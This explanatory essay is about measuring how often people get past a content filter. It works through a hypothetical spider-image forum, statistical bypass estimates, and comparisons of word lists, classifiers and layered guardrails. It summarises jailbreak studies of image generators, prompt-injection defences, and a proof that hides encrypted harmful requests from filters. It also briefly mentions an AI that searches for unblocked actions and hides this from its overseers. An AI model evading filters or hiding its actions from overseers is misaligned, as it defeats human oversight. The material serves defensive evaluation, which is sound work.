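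In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a random search needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never found one on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is above the roughly $14,200 that the search would have taken. The report warns that these prices apply only to FAR.AI's own tools and that a skilled attacker could do better. A narrow bypass of the kind Amazon reported would probably cost less, since a universal jailbreak is harder to achieve.

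*The Attacker Moves Second* includes a count of tries, although the study was not designed to measure how hard each defence was to break. The table gives some results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the test, and ordinary tasks are the user's own requests. Spotlighting marks part of the agent's input and tells the model to pay special attention to the marks.

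| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to the median number of tries the search needed to succeed. PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The medians understate the protection because they leave out scenarios in which the search failed after 800 tries, which were 29% of the scenarios for PIGuard.

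The forum can calculate a similar figure from its success rates. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, half of all searchers will have succeeded by try *n*, where:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Rounded up, this gives five tries for version 1, where *p* is 15%, and 25 for version 2, where *p* is 2.75% on new draws. A merely curious member might make five attempts but probably not 25. Someone who persists will leave a long run of similar requests in the log, which the operator can notice.

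The calculation is more reliable than timing a single searcher. Even on version 2, about 13% of searchers would succeed within the first five tries by luck. An operator who timed only one of those lucky searchers might conclude that the patch had no effect.

The effort needed to find the first bypass matters less once people share what they find. If one member spends an evening finding a description that gets past the filter and posts it in a thread, everyone else needs only one try.

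## Estimating what is left and deciding when to search again

Before running the fresh search, the operator could have roughly predicted how version 2 would do from two numbers in the log of the first search: 400 tries, and 12 phrasings that each got a spider past version 1 exactly once.

### Counting the phrasings found once

Imagine that the operator writes each of the 400 tries on a slip of paper, draws one slip at random and treats it as the last try of the search. That try would have been a new discovery only if it succeeded with a phrasing that appears on none of the other 399 slips. Twelve slips fit this description. Any try could have come last, so the chance that the last one discovers something new is about:

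$$\frac{\text{phrasings found exactly once}}{\text{tries}} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\%$$

The chance for the 401st try is almost the same. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it for codebreaking in the Second World War.

A little algebra gives the same result. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one try succeeds with phrasing $i$. To appear exactly once in $n$ tries, a phrasing has to turn up in one of $n$ places and nowhere else. To be the next discovery, it has to be absent from all $n$ tries and then turn up:

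$$\text{expected number found once} = \sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

$$\text{chance that the next try finds a new one} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

Dividing the first line by $n$ gives the second, apart from one factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for any rare phrasing. Both sums include the phrasings that nobody has found, so the operator doesn't need to know how many there are.

Version 2 adds blocks for only the 25 phrasings in the log, so the unseen ones remain. At a success rate of 3% per draw, 400 new draws should produce about 12 successes, and the fresh search found 11. The close match is partly luck, because with numbers this small, anything from about 5 to 23 would have been unsurprising.

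The operator has to count phrasings the way the patch blocks them. Version 2 matches whole words, so "orb-weaver" and "orb-weavers" are two phrasings, but they would be one under a pattern that covers plurals. If four of the 12 were plurals of names that had turned up several times, eight would remain, and the prediction for a pattern-based patch would be 2%.

The informed search had 36 successes in 400 tries, three times as many as predicted. The estimate covers only further tries from the same four sources in the same proportions, so this result does not refute it. Testers who had read the blocklist immediately tried plurals, which a thesaurus rarely supplies. The operator can't apply the formula to the informed search either. The forum counted each successful phrasing only once in that search, so all 36 would be "found once" by definition, and the testers chose each try based on the previous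 one.

Members' requests act as another search, different from the earlier ones. About 15% of their requests for a spider pass version 2 of the filter, although the generator may not draw a spider for all of them.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate can depend on the search. The researchers, who work at the AI security company White Circle, tested whether image generators would produce nudity that the makers prohibit. Their program, also called RISE, first evolves general strategies for writing requests and then reuses the five best. On OpenAI's DALL·E 3, people confirmed a violation for 5.16% of the requests in the first phase and 13.33% in the second. The two phases used the same generator and criteria and differed only in how requests were chosen.

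### The same estimate in software testing

Ecologists use Good–Turing to estimate how likely the next insect they catch is to belong to a species they haven't caught before. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* treats each input as a caught animal whose species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the code.

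A fuzzer that runs for a year without finding a fault has not proved that there is none, and Böhme cites an older argument that such a run justifies no confidence at all. The tester can instead estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a fault. If a client wants that chance to be at most one in 100 million, the tester can estimate how many more inputs are needed. The same calculation could save computing time. In 2018 Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects and gave each project roughly the same share, although some had stopped making progress after a few hours.

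Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, so their tries aren't independent. Böhme tested the estimates on one of them, AFL, in runs totaling 8.2 months on six programs. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the inputs accumulated. So a little guidance in a search doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate, but AFL makes far more tries than the forum, and 400 may be too few for the bias to fade.

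The estimate can also help when a fuzzer has found no faults. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. A first fault would be new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour of any kind. The bound is useful for software because many inputs take the same paths. On the forum, almost every request is worded differently, so the chance of seeing a new wording is always close to 100%. The bound is therefore useless there, and a search that finds nothing needs a different calculation.

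### When a search finds nothing

Suppose 400 fresh tries all fail to bypass a later version of the filter, which has patterns for every spider name. The Good–Turing estimate of the residual bypass rate is then 0/400, or zero. This is too optimistic, because a filter with a residual bypass rate of 0.1% would produce the same result two times out of three.

A more useful figure is the highest rate that could plausibly have produced no successes. By convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5%:

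$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.75\%$$

If the true rate were above 0.75%, a search of this size would find at least one bypass more than 95% of the time, so 0.75% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

A rate of 0.75% sounds low, but people can try more than once. Someone who makes 100 tries at that rate succeeds with a probability of:

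$$1-(1-0.0075)^{100} \approx 53\%$$

The table shows how the bound falls as the search gets longer.

| Fresh tries, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound per try | Chance of success within 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The operator simply can't tell from 400 tries.

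The bound also applies only to the search that produced it. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three older attack methods against DALL·E 3, including SneakyPrompt, the guided search from 2023. None produced a picture that people confirmed as a violation. Anyone who had tested DALL·E 3 only with those methods would have calculated a low bound, yet RISE reached 13.33% on the same generator.

### Two teams and their overlap

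Good–Turing estimates a rate. To estimate how many bypasses exist, the operator can have two teams search the same version separately and compare their finds. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists do something similar when they mark and release the animals they catch, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Say the first team finds 20 bypasses and the second finds 15, with six in common. The first team has then found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the bypasses, the total is:

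$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

Together the teams have seen 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 of them, which leaves about 21 unseen. This figure is rough, because the estimated total would be 60 with five bypasses in common and 43 with seven.

The estimate is usually too low because some bypasses are much easier to find than others. Suppose five of the six shared finds are names from the first page of a field guide, which both teams were bound to try. Those five make the first team's coverage look better than it is. Without them, the first team has 15 finds and the second has ten, with one in common:

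$$\frac{15 \times 10}{1} = 150$$

That suggests 150 harder bypasses, whereas the first calculation allowed for only 45. A single shared find is too little evidence to support a figure of 150, but the difference shows how badly a few easy finds can distort the estimate. Dividing the work between the teams causes the opposite error. If one team looks for names and the other for descriptions, they will share fewer finds than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too high.

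Even a good estimate covers only the bypasses that the teams could have found. Unlike the species in a forest, descriptions of a spider are not limited in number, because anyone can make up a new one. The number of bypasses also matters less to members than how often people use them, since 21 obscure phrasings may let through fewer spiders than one obvious plural. The forum therefore relies mainly on the rate of use, and treats the overlap between teams as a warning. If two competent teams find few of the same bypasses, many more probably remain.

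### How the assumptions fail

These calculations depend on independent tries, an unchanged method and a reliable judge. None of the three is guaranteed.

A language model asked for five descriptions at once tends to return five versions of one idea. If the 400 tries consist of 80 such groups, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, they provide only about as much information as 80 independent tries. If no try succeeds, the upper bound is then 3.7% instead of 0.75%. Groups also distort the Good–Turing estimate. A phrasing that appears in all five versions is counted as found five times, even if the model came up with it only once, so the count of phrasings found once is too low. Asking for one description at a time, in separate sessions and from several models, reduces both problems.

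The search method can change without anyone deciding to change it. Testers improve with practice or get bored, and the company behind a language model may update it. The forum's record of requests, one of the sources for the search, is certain to change, because after version 2 blocks "orb-weaver", members who want a spider will word their requests differently. Drawing from that record again is therefore not quite the same search as before, even if the operator follows the same procedure.

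Errors by the judge can be the most damaging. In the first search, 80 pictures contained no spider. A judge who wrongly saw a spider in 5% of them would add four false successes, raising the total only from 60 to 64. But the four would probably all have different phrasings, so the number of phrasings found once would rise from 12 to 16 and the Good–Turing estimate from 3% to 4%.

False alarms matter more after a patch because real successes are rarer. If the fresh search also produced 80 pictures without a spider, the same judge would report 15 successes instead of 11. Overlooked spiders make the count too low, and the risk is greatest when a search seems to find nothing. If the judge detects only half of the spiders, the upper bound after 400 tries with no reported success doubles to 1.5%.

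Kharlapenko and colleagues show that automated judges can be much worse than this. Annotators from their team labelled about 1,300 generated images, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of programs that earlier studies had used. For nudity on DALL·E 3, the results included:

| Judge | Share of real violations it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8% | 67% |
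| InternVL2 | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with strict written criteria | 70% | 67% |

If NudeNet judged 400 tries and reported no successes, the true success rate could still be about 9%. InternVL2 instead overcounts successes, since about two thirds of its alarms were false. When the researchers rescored one earlier attack method's results with the Gemini judge, the method's successes fell from 55 of 75 requests to five.

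The Gemini judge reported success for 24.44% of RISE's second-phase requests to DALL·E 3, but people confirmed only a little over half of these, which gives the 13.33% above. Checking only the reported successes removes false alarms but doesn't find the violations that the judge missed. The forum's operator should therefore also check a random sample of the pictures that the judge passed as free of spiders.

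Human judges disagree too. The annotators' agreement scores were between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and between 0.24 and 0.38 for violence, hate, suicide and self-injury, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It is probably easier to agree on whether a dark smudge is a spider, but two people should still judge the doubtful pictures separately.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

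An operator who can stop whenever the results look good can get a clean result from a poor filter. If 1% of tries still get past the filter, a batch of 100 tries has a 37% chance of finding nothing. An operator who runs batches until one is clean has a 90% chance of getting a clean one within five batches. The operator may then be tempted to report that batch and describe the earlier ones as practice.

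The forum writes down its stopping rule before the next search, which will make 400 new draws, with ten planted phrasings as a control. Work on the filter stops if no more than three draws succeed and the testers rediscover at least eight of the planted phrasings. Three successes in 400 draws give a 95% upper bound of about 1.9%, so the success rate against a filter that meets the rule is probably below 2%.

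| True residual bypass rate | Chance of three successes or fewer in 400 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 2.75% | less than 1% |

The rule is strict, since a filter with a true rate of 1% would fail it more than half the time. A longer search with a proportionate limit would separate good filters from bad ones more reliably, but someone would have to judge the extra pictures.

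The search also has to be large enough for the target. A forum with a target of 0.1% would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

Version 2 had 11 successes, so it fails the rule. Good–Turing can now help the operator choose the next patch. The 11 successes came from nine phrasings, seven of which appeared once. If the operator simply added the nine to the blocklist, the predicted rate would be:

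$$\frac{7}{400} = 1.75\%$$

The next search would then have about seven successes, and the filter would probably fail again. These nine additions would cut the rate by only one percentage point, whereas the first 25 cut it by about 12. The repair suggested by the informed search, turning the listed names into patterns, is more promising.

The rule also limits over-blocking, because otherwise the operator could pass by banning "web" and "eight-legged". It allows at most three rounds of patching. If the filter still fails after the third, the operator has to consider another kind of filter instead of lowering the standard.

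### Events that call for a new search

A search result applies only to one filter, one generator and the words people were using at the time, so the forum's rule also lists the events that require a new search.

One is a new patch, whether the operator adds an entry, deletes one or makes an exception.

Another is a new model behind the filter. In October 2026 White Circle used its method on newer image generators from Google and OpenAI, and both failed more often than their predecessors. EURweb gives these success rates:

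| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

A request counted as a success if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules. The results come from a determined, guided search, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see such pictures. The original study allowed about 500 requests per model in its second phase. With samples of that size, increases this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

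Nobody has established the cause. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report, gives two explanations that White Circle considers possible. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more work into new abilities than into safeguards. Watson identifies the newer OpenAI product as ChatGPT Images 2.5. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its safety measures have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions. Adding to the old safeguards evidently doesn't guarantee that a new model will be as hard to misuse as the old one.

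The first explanation would apply to the spider forum. Some of the 80 tries that passed version 1 without producing a spider failed because the generator misinterpreted the description. A better generator would interpret more of these descriptions correctly and draw a spider. Version 2 has no entries for those wordings, so they would become bypasses without any change to the filter.

A small routine check could easily miss a change of this kind. Suppose the forum makes 50 random tries a week and raises the alarm at five or more successes. If version 2's rate returned to 15%, the alarm would go off in about 89% of weeks. If the rate doubled from 2.75% to 5.5%, it would go off in only about one week in seven. Even a full search would produce about 22 successes on average instead of 11, which is barely enough to tell the two rates apart. The forum should therefore run at least a full search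 whenever the generator changes, without waiting for the weekly check to raise an alarm.

New slang can make a result out of date even if the operator changes nothing. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, describe this happening on Chinese platforms, which mostly have to compile their own lists of banned words. Users there replaced the word for "government" with characters that sound the same but mean "totally rotten", until that phrase was banned too. As late as 2015, posts with such homophones stayed online three times as long as similar posts without them. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, which removed most of the advantage.

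Slang appears gradually, so it provides no obvious date for a new search. China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025, uses a calendar instead. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) includes an appendix of reference methods with these minimums:

| What the provider maintains | Minimum size | Update at least |
|---|---|---|
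| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | weekly |
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | monthly |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | monthly |
| Questions the service should not refuse | 500 | monthly |

The last row is a check on over-blocking, with questions on subjects such as Chinese history, customs and geography. The standard's main text also requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessments after important model updates.

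Monthly updates keep the questions current, but the standard suggests using a bank of test questions to optimise a model and then testing the model again. Unless the second test has new questions, it is largely a regression test.

Batke and Edelson cite purchasing records from 2020 in which China's internet regulator commissioned an automated system to post forbidden material on commercial platforms and observe their responses in real time. This is close to a continuous search by someone other than the editors of the blocklists.

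A reported incident should also lead to a new search, not just a patch for the reported wording. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard said that small changes to a widely known prompt template had made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards against such requests. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that Mindgard's researchers then found other ways around them.

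If a member of the spider forum reports a spider, the operator can block the wording that got it past the filter the same day. The operator can't use the report in any of the formulas, because nobody knows how many unsuccessful requests members made before it. In the next search, the testers can use the reported wording as a starting point for a separate guided search for related wordings, while the 400 random draws show whether the overall rate has changed.

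## When to stop adding words and use another kind of filter

Suppose the operator keeps patching until the forum's rule allows no more rounds. For version 3, the operator turns the listed names into patterns and adds every spider name in a field guide. For versions 4 and 5, the operator adds the wordings that the previous search found and a few related words. After every patch, the operator makes 400 new draws and counts the refusals in a sample of ordinary requests.

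| Version | Successes in 400 new draws | Successes that were descriptions | Innocent requests stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 130 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 240 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 390 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 650 |

Version 5 fails because the search had seven successes and the rule allows only three. A version 6 would probably fail too. The number of successes has not fallen since version 3, while the filter now refuses 410 more innocent requests a day. The new finds are all descriptions, and no two of the seven used the same phrasing. If the operator blocked those seven, the Good–Turing estimate of the next version's success rate would be 7/400, or 1.75%, the same as version 5's rate.

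It is best to look for these signs together. A flat count on its own may only mean that the testers have improved.

### What a list of words cannot do

A meaning has no complete list of wordings. A spider is an animal with eight legs, or nine minus one, or ten minus two, and so on without end. A limit on length makes the number finite but doesn't help much. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word requests is:

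$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$$

Nearly all of these are nonsense, but a blocklist of 10,000 entries cannot cover even the sensible ones that describe a spider.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar point about computer programs. Padding a dangerous program with instructions that never run gives a new program that does the same thing. There are infinitely many such copies, so no finite list of banned programs contains them all. A blocked word covers more than a banned program does, since "tarantula" blocks every sentence that contains it, but a description of a spider doesn't have to contain any particular word. A padded program still works, whereas padding a description eventually confuses the image generator.

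The same word can also have both innocent and forbidden meanings. "Draw a huntsman" sometimes produces a man and sometimes a spider, so a filter that checks only the request will be wrong in one of those cases.

Finally, the harm may lie in a combination of harmless words. The operator could block "eight" and "legs" when they occur together, but that would also block a request for a picture of two chairs with eight legs in total. People can also spread a combination over several requests. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who asks a chatbot for several harmless pieces of code in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware. A forum member could likewise request a round body and some thin legs separately, then join them in a photo editor. Any filter that judges one request at a time misses this, including most alternatives to a word list.

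### A classifier that reads the meaning

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score a whole text, so it can catch a description that nobody has listed, but its mistakes are harder to predict or explain than a keyword filter's.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes a direct comparison on its 6,432 risky prompts, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are averages over 14 categories, and a prompt counts if at least one of its two pictures was risky.

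| Filter | Prompts that still gave a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier trained on sexual content | 66.2% |
| Image classifier for other disturbing content | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

The researchers built the word list by extracting keywords from the same prompts used to score it, so its top score is close to a regression test result. When they attacked the filters with new wordings, invented words got past the list. Invented words were the least effective attack against the text classifier, which still recognised their meaning, but metaphors written by a language model got past it.

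Those figures cover only risky prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) also measures innocent ones. Adding a classifier to check prompts cut the number of harmful prompts a chatbot answered from 527 of 720 (73.2%) to 17 (2.4%). But refusals of innocent prompts rose from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). The innocent prompts come from a test set designed to sound dangerous, so the rate on everyday text should be lower. One of the three original refusals was counted by mistake, because the study's keyword-based scoring program misread a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties.

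A classifier can both miss attacks and flag innocent prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares commercial and open guard models on several jailbreak techniques. For two of the techniques, three of the models detected less than 7% of attacks. Two other products detected 92% and 52%, but also flagged between 41% and 64% of innocent prompts written in the same style.

### A classifier that is patched every few days

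Retraining a classifier is usually much slower than editing a list. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated most of the work. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the system, which has updated the company's commercial guardrail since April 2026:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms that the guardrail is missing a new type of attack or a new harmful topic, and collects at least 30 examples.
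2. Language models write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmful. For a new topic such as gambling, the innocent half covers the same subject, so the guardrail can't simply learn to block the topic.
3. The system checks the texts. It keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the rest.
4. It retrains the guardrail on everything kept so far. It releases the new version only if that version does well on the new threat and has not become much worse on the old ones.

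A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the attack then went to the security team.

The figures for two of the threats show an advantage over a word list.

| Threat | Harmful texts caught, before → after | Innocent texts blocked, before → after |
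|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

Adding words to a list can only increase the number of texts it blocks, while retraining a classifier can reduce both missed texts and wrongly blocked ones. But if the forum's classifier blocked 1.5% of its 99,800 innocent requests, it would refuse about 1,500 a day, more than twice as many as version 5. Birthday cards are probably easier to judge than texts about gambling, but the operator would have to measure this before switching.

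Ming and colleagues drew their test sets from real customer traffic after setting aside the examples that had guided the writing of the training texts, so no example was used for both. They also tested the guardrail on separate reproductions of three published attacks, with good results. These were held-out attacks of known types, not a fresh search by people trying to get past the new version. One test set also seems to have influenced the training, because the reported test results match both the score that led to more training against one attack and the later score on which the guardrail was approved for release.

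The patches generalised well within a threat but barely to other threats. The guardrail scores 100 only if it catches every harmful text and blocks no innocent one. The first update, aimed at requests rewritten in classical Chinese, raised the score for false claims about territory only from 21.6 to 24.6. The next update, aimed at such claims, raised it to 99.0.

### Checking the picture

An image classifier could examine the finished picture, regardless of how the member described it. This suits the forum because a spider is visible in the picture even if the member used a riddle to ask for it. The forum would have to pay for pictures that the classifier then blocks, and members would wait slightly longer.

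In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), people wrote harmless-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Text classifiers missed about 69% of the prompts that human raters considered unsafe, while image classifiers missed about 14% of the unsafe pictures.

The image filters in T2I-RiskyPrompt did much worse, largely because each detected only certain kinds of content. The one trained on sexual content cut the rate for explicit pictures from 97.6% to 17.2%, but for weapons only from 84.6% to 81.6%. *Going PLACES* (2026) found a similar problem with pictures that participants in the Global South had judged harmful. ShieldGemma 2, an image moderation model from Google, rated 55.5% of them safe. It checked only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, but it also missed about half of the violent pictures.

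An operator can improve such a check by asking a precise question. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, a small model that reads images identified risky pictures with 71.0% accuracy when given a general definition of each category, and with 91.8% accuracy when the instructions named the visual elements to look for. "Is there a spider in this picture?" is precise in this way, though tiny, half-hidden or heavily stylised spiders would still be hard to detect.

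### An allowlist

An allowlist permits only what the operator has approved. The forum could replace the text box with menus of 200 subjects, 20 styles and 30 backgrounds, which would still allow 120,000 combinations. This would stop users from describing a spider, but also from asking for their own dog in a party hat. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a pre-approved set makes a model much less useful.

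An allowlist also fails if one approved item accepts free text. Franco and Gershenson show this for AI agents with a list of approved tools. If the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs any program it receives, the agent can pass it a forbidden program as data. Similarly, a box for "other details" on the forum would let users type in a forbidden request. The generator can also add spiders that nobody requested, and a haunted house is an obvious background to test for this.

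### Several layers

The forum could keep its word list and check the pictures as well. Version 2 lets through 30 of the 200 daily requests for a spider. If an image check caught 90% of the resulting spider pictures, at most three a day would get through, provided the two filters' errors were unrelated.

Different filters' mistakes often aren't independent. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, the four filters together still let 8.9% of prompts produce a risky picture, compared with about 2% if their mistakes had been independent within each category. Adding a second filter does little if neither recognises the content. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests prompts whose harm depends on knowledge of a particular culture. A prompt filter passed 98.9% of them, and on average 96.3% got past both that filter and the generator's own image check.

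*TYPO* (2026) gives another example, an attack that puts harmful writing inside the picture. The attack got past a word list 95% of the time. It got past two image checks 95% and 78% of the time, and those checks blocked 1% and 7% of innocent inputs, respectively.

Running the word list before a slower filter would barely reduce the slower filter's workload, since version 2 stops only 300 of 100,000 requests. Using the list to select requests for a closer check would be more useful. The broad patch, which included "web" and "eight-legged", matched 1,000 requests a day, of which 820 were innocent. If the forum sent those 1,000 to a classifier instead of refusing them, and the classifier wrongly blocked a tenth of the innocent ones, the forum would refuse 82 innocent requests instead of 820. The 20 spider requests that contain none of the listed words would still get through.

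Some useful layers, such as limits on the rate and size of requests, don't depend on the wording. In Maiorano's test, paraphrasing weakened the phrase filter but had no measurable effect on these limits. They can't detect spiders, but the forum could use such a limit to slow down members who keep rewording a refused request.

### Whether any filter can be complete

Two theoretical papers examine whether better engineering could ever produce a perfect filter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter on a model's output that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else. If the model can produce any finite text, as the paper assumes, such a filter exists only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks it.

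If a perfect filter exists, then the rule is decidable. Given any text, a program can try every prompt and every random choice until the model produces that text, then run the filter on it to determine whether it breaks the rule. Conversely, a program that decides the rule is itself a perfect filter.

A keyword filter can perfectly enforce the rule "contains none of these phrases" because that rule is decidable. The forum has trouble because its real rule is about spiders rather than phrases. Rules about what any program will do when it runs, or about whether any statement in arithmetic is true, are undecidable. A filter that blocks every violation of such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

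We can't infer from the theorem how often a filter makes mistakes in practice, because the infinitely many errors could all be on texts that nobody ever writes. The theorem also doesn't apply to outputs of limited length. A perfect filter for those always exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to build it. The forum's pictures have a fixed size, so the theorem does not rule out a perfect spider detector.

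Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to create. One such puzzle asks for:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = p \times q$$

Anyone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all. The creator knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent $2^{10}=1{,}024$ shrinks to 4, and the answer is $2^4=16$. Squaring ten times gives the same answer but takes longer. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger $t$.

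In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues prove that some models exist that no such filter can protect, if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. They admit that the model in their proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. The result gives no error rate for ordinary models. They prove a similar result for output filters, even slow ones, but in that proof the harm is hidden behind a puzzle. They note that output filtering is easy when harmful outputs are easy to recognize. A person can usually recognize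 a spider at a glance.

Both results are therefore good reasons to distrust a vendor who promises a perfect filter for everything, but not to give up on a filter for one recognisable kind of picture.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, described a related problem with AI systems that pursue goals. If designers forbid the action a system rates best, the system may choose the most similar action they haven't forbidden. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, designers tell an AI to make people happy. When they prohibit giving people heroin, the AI finds another drug with much the same effect.

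Yudkowsky expects this when a system searches for whatever best meets its goal, there are too many similar options to list, and the system doesn't fully share its designers' values. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer could ban the centre square and check every alternative.

The spider forum meets the second condition, and its members do the searching. Most of the phrasings that succeeded in the informed search of version 2 were slight variants of listed names, which are about the nearest unblocked wordings possible. The theory also predicts that a patched problem will return when the system gains new options, which may happen when the forum installs a better generator.

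The likeness is limited, because neither the filter nor the generator has a goal of drawing spiders. The people searching have different aims, and most soon give up or ask for something else. Yudkowsky is concerned about an AI that does the searching itself, doesn't tire, and may hide what it is doing from the people who would patch it. The forum can also tolerate finding out about a failure afterwards, whereas a powerful AI might do lasting damage first. Word filters therefore provide little evidence about how such an AI would behave.

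*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends that an AI choose only from approved kinds of action, much like an allowlist. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an online post about AI safety, instead proposes treating specific rules as examples from which an AI could learn a general one. If a cleaning robot told not to break white vases breaks a blue one, adding a rule about blue vases leaves the red ones at risk. The robot could instead learn from these rules not to break vases at all. Training a classifier on the forum's 60 original bypasses would apply the same idea.

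A commenter on the post objected that this works only if the intended rule is simpler than the wrong rules that also fit the examples. A classifier trained on the forum's bypasses might learn to block any request that mentions legs. Sangfor's training data includes innocent look-alikes, which are a sensible precaution against this, and the forum could likewise add harmless requests about octopuses and chairs.

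### What word lists still do well

The case for a word list is clearest when the filter has to block exact names. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, 2.3% of prompts produced a company's logo with the word list, compared with 62.7% with the text classifier. The list contained the logos in the test and the classifier had no training on copyright, but an operator who has to protect 200 known brands can also list them all.

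A list also suits a legal duty to block particular words or names, such as a court order about one person. The operator can enforce that wording exactly and show which entry caused each refusal. If the duty applies to meaning rather than particular words, such as a ban on encouraging violence, a list provides much weaker evidence of compliance.

In an incident, speed matters most. An operator can add a term to a word list within minutes, while Sangfor's fastest retraining took about 16 hours. The list can hold back a spreading phrase until the retrained filter is ready. The operator should then review the temporary entry, or the list will gradually fill with terms from past incidents.

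### Testing the replacement

The forum returns to version 3 of the word list, because the later additions blocked hundreds of innocent requests without a visible benefit. It also adds an image check for spiders. This combination needs its own fresh search, and the operator has to change the procedure in two ways.

The image check must not also act as the judge. If the same program did both jobs, it would already have classified every delivered picture as free of spiders, so the search would report no bypasses, however many there were. The forum asks two people to judge the pictures instead.

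The operator can no longer plant ten bypasses just by deleting ten entries from the test copy's blocklist, because the image check would catch most of the spiders. So the operator also switches off the image check for requests that contain those ten phrasings.

In 400 new draws, two requests get a spider past both filters, and the testers rediscover nine of the ten planted phrasings. Together, the filters meet the forum's rule. They stop about 340 innocent requests a day, roughly half as many as version 5 did. Of these, 100 are for pictures of crabs, empty webs and other things that the image check mistakes for spiders.

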